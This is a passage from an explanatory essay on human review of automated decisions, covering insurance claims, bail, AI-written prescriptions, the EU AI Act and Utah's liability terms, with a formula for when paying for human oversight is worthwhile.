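Without a record of outcomes, nobody can tell whether her reviews help. If she never overrides the software, its decisions may be nearly perfect, or she may have stopped checking them. The insurer could find out by mixing in claims with known answers and counting how many wrong decisions she corrects and how many right ones she changes to wrong ones. These counts would estimate q and r directly. Someone would need to remove the test claims before they affect a customer.

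The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. A 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch, so a company that wants its oversight to work will still have to measure that share, q, for itself.

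### When people want a person anyway

In the Quinnipiac poll, most Americans wanted a human to read a scan alongside a more accurate AI. The review rule can include this preference. Let H be the value that the affected person places on having a human involved. A review is then worth paying for if

$$L\,[(1-p)\,q - p\,r] + H > \text{cost of review}$$

With the insurer's figures and software that is right 99% of the time, a review adds about $14 in expected error costs and costs $20 to carry out, so H has to be more than $34 for the review to be worthwhile. A defendant who faces prison might well value a human judge at far more than that. Someone claiming for a lost suitcase probably wouldn't pay $34 for a person to look at the claim.

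It also matters who bears the risk of a less accurate decision. A patient who prefers a less accurate dermatologist bears it herself, but if a city keeps judges in charge of bail because residents prefer it, the risk falls on other people. If the judges do worse than the algorithm, as they did in the mid-Atlantic city, the victims of the extra crimes might not share the residents' preference.

There are also reasons besides accuracy to want a person to decide. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability". A physician can listen to a patient's objections, explain her choice and lose her licence if she is negligent. But a physician's name on a decision doesn't provide any of this alone. In the acne pilot, every prescription will carry a clinician's name although no person writes it, and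 in the last stage a physician may never see up to 90% of them.

The company can be accountable instead. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to limit its liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. This seems fairer than blaming a clinician for a prescription she never saw, and it gives the company a reason to keep checking the software it chose.

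An organisation can also let the AI decide and give anyone affected the right to appeal to a person. This is a form of deferral in which the affected person chooses the cases. They may have information the software lacks, such as that a hospital bill it rejected as a duplicate was for a second operation, so appeals direct human time to cases where it is likely to help. But people rarely appeal against mistakes in their favour, and some with a good case won't have the time or confidence to make it. The organisation would still need to review a random sample of the decisions that nobody appeals.
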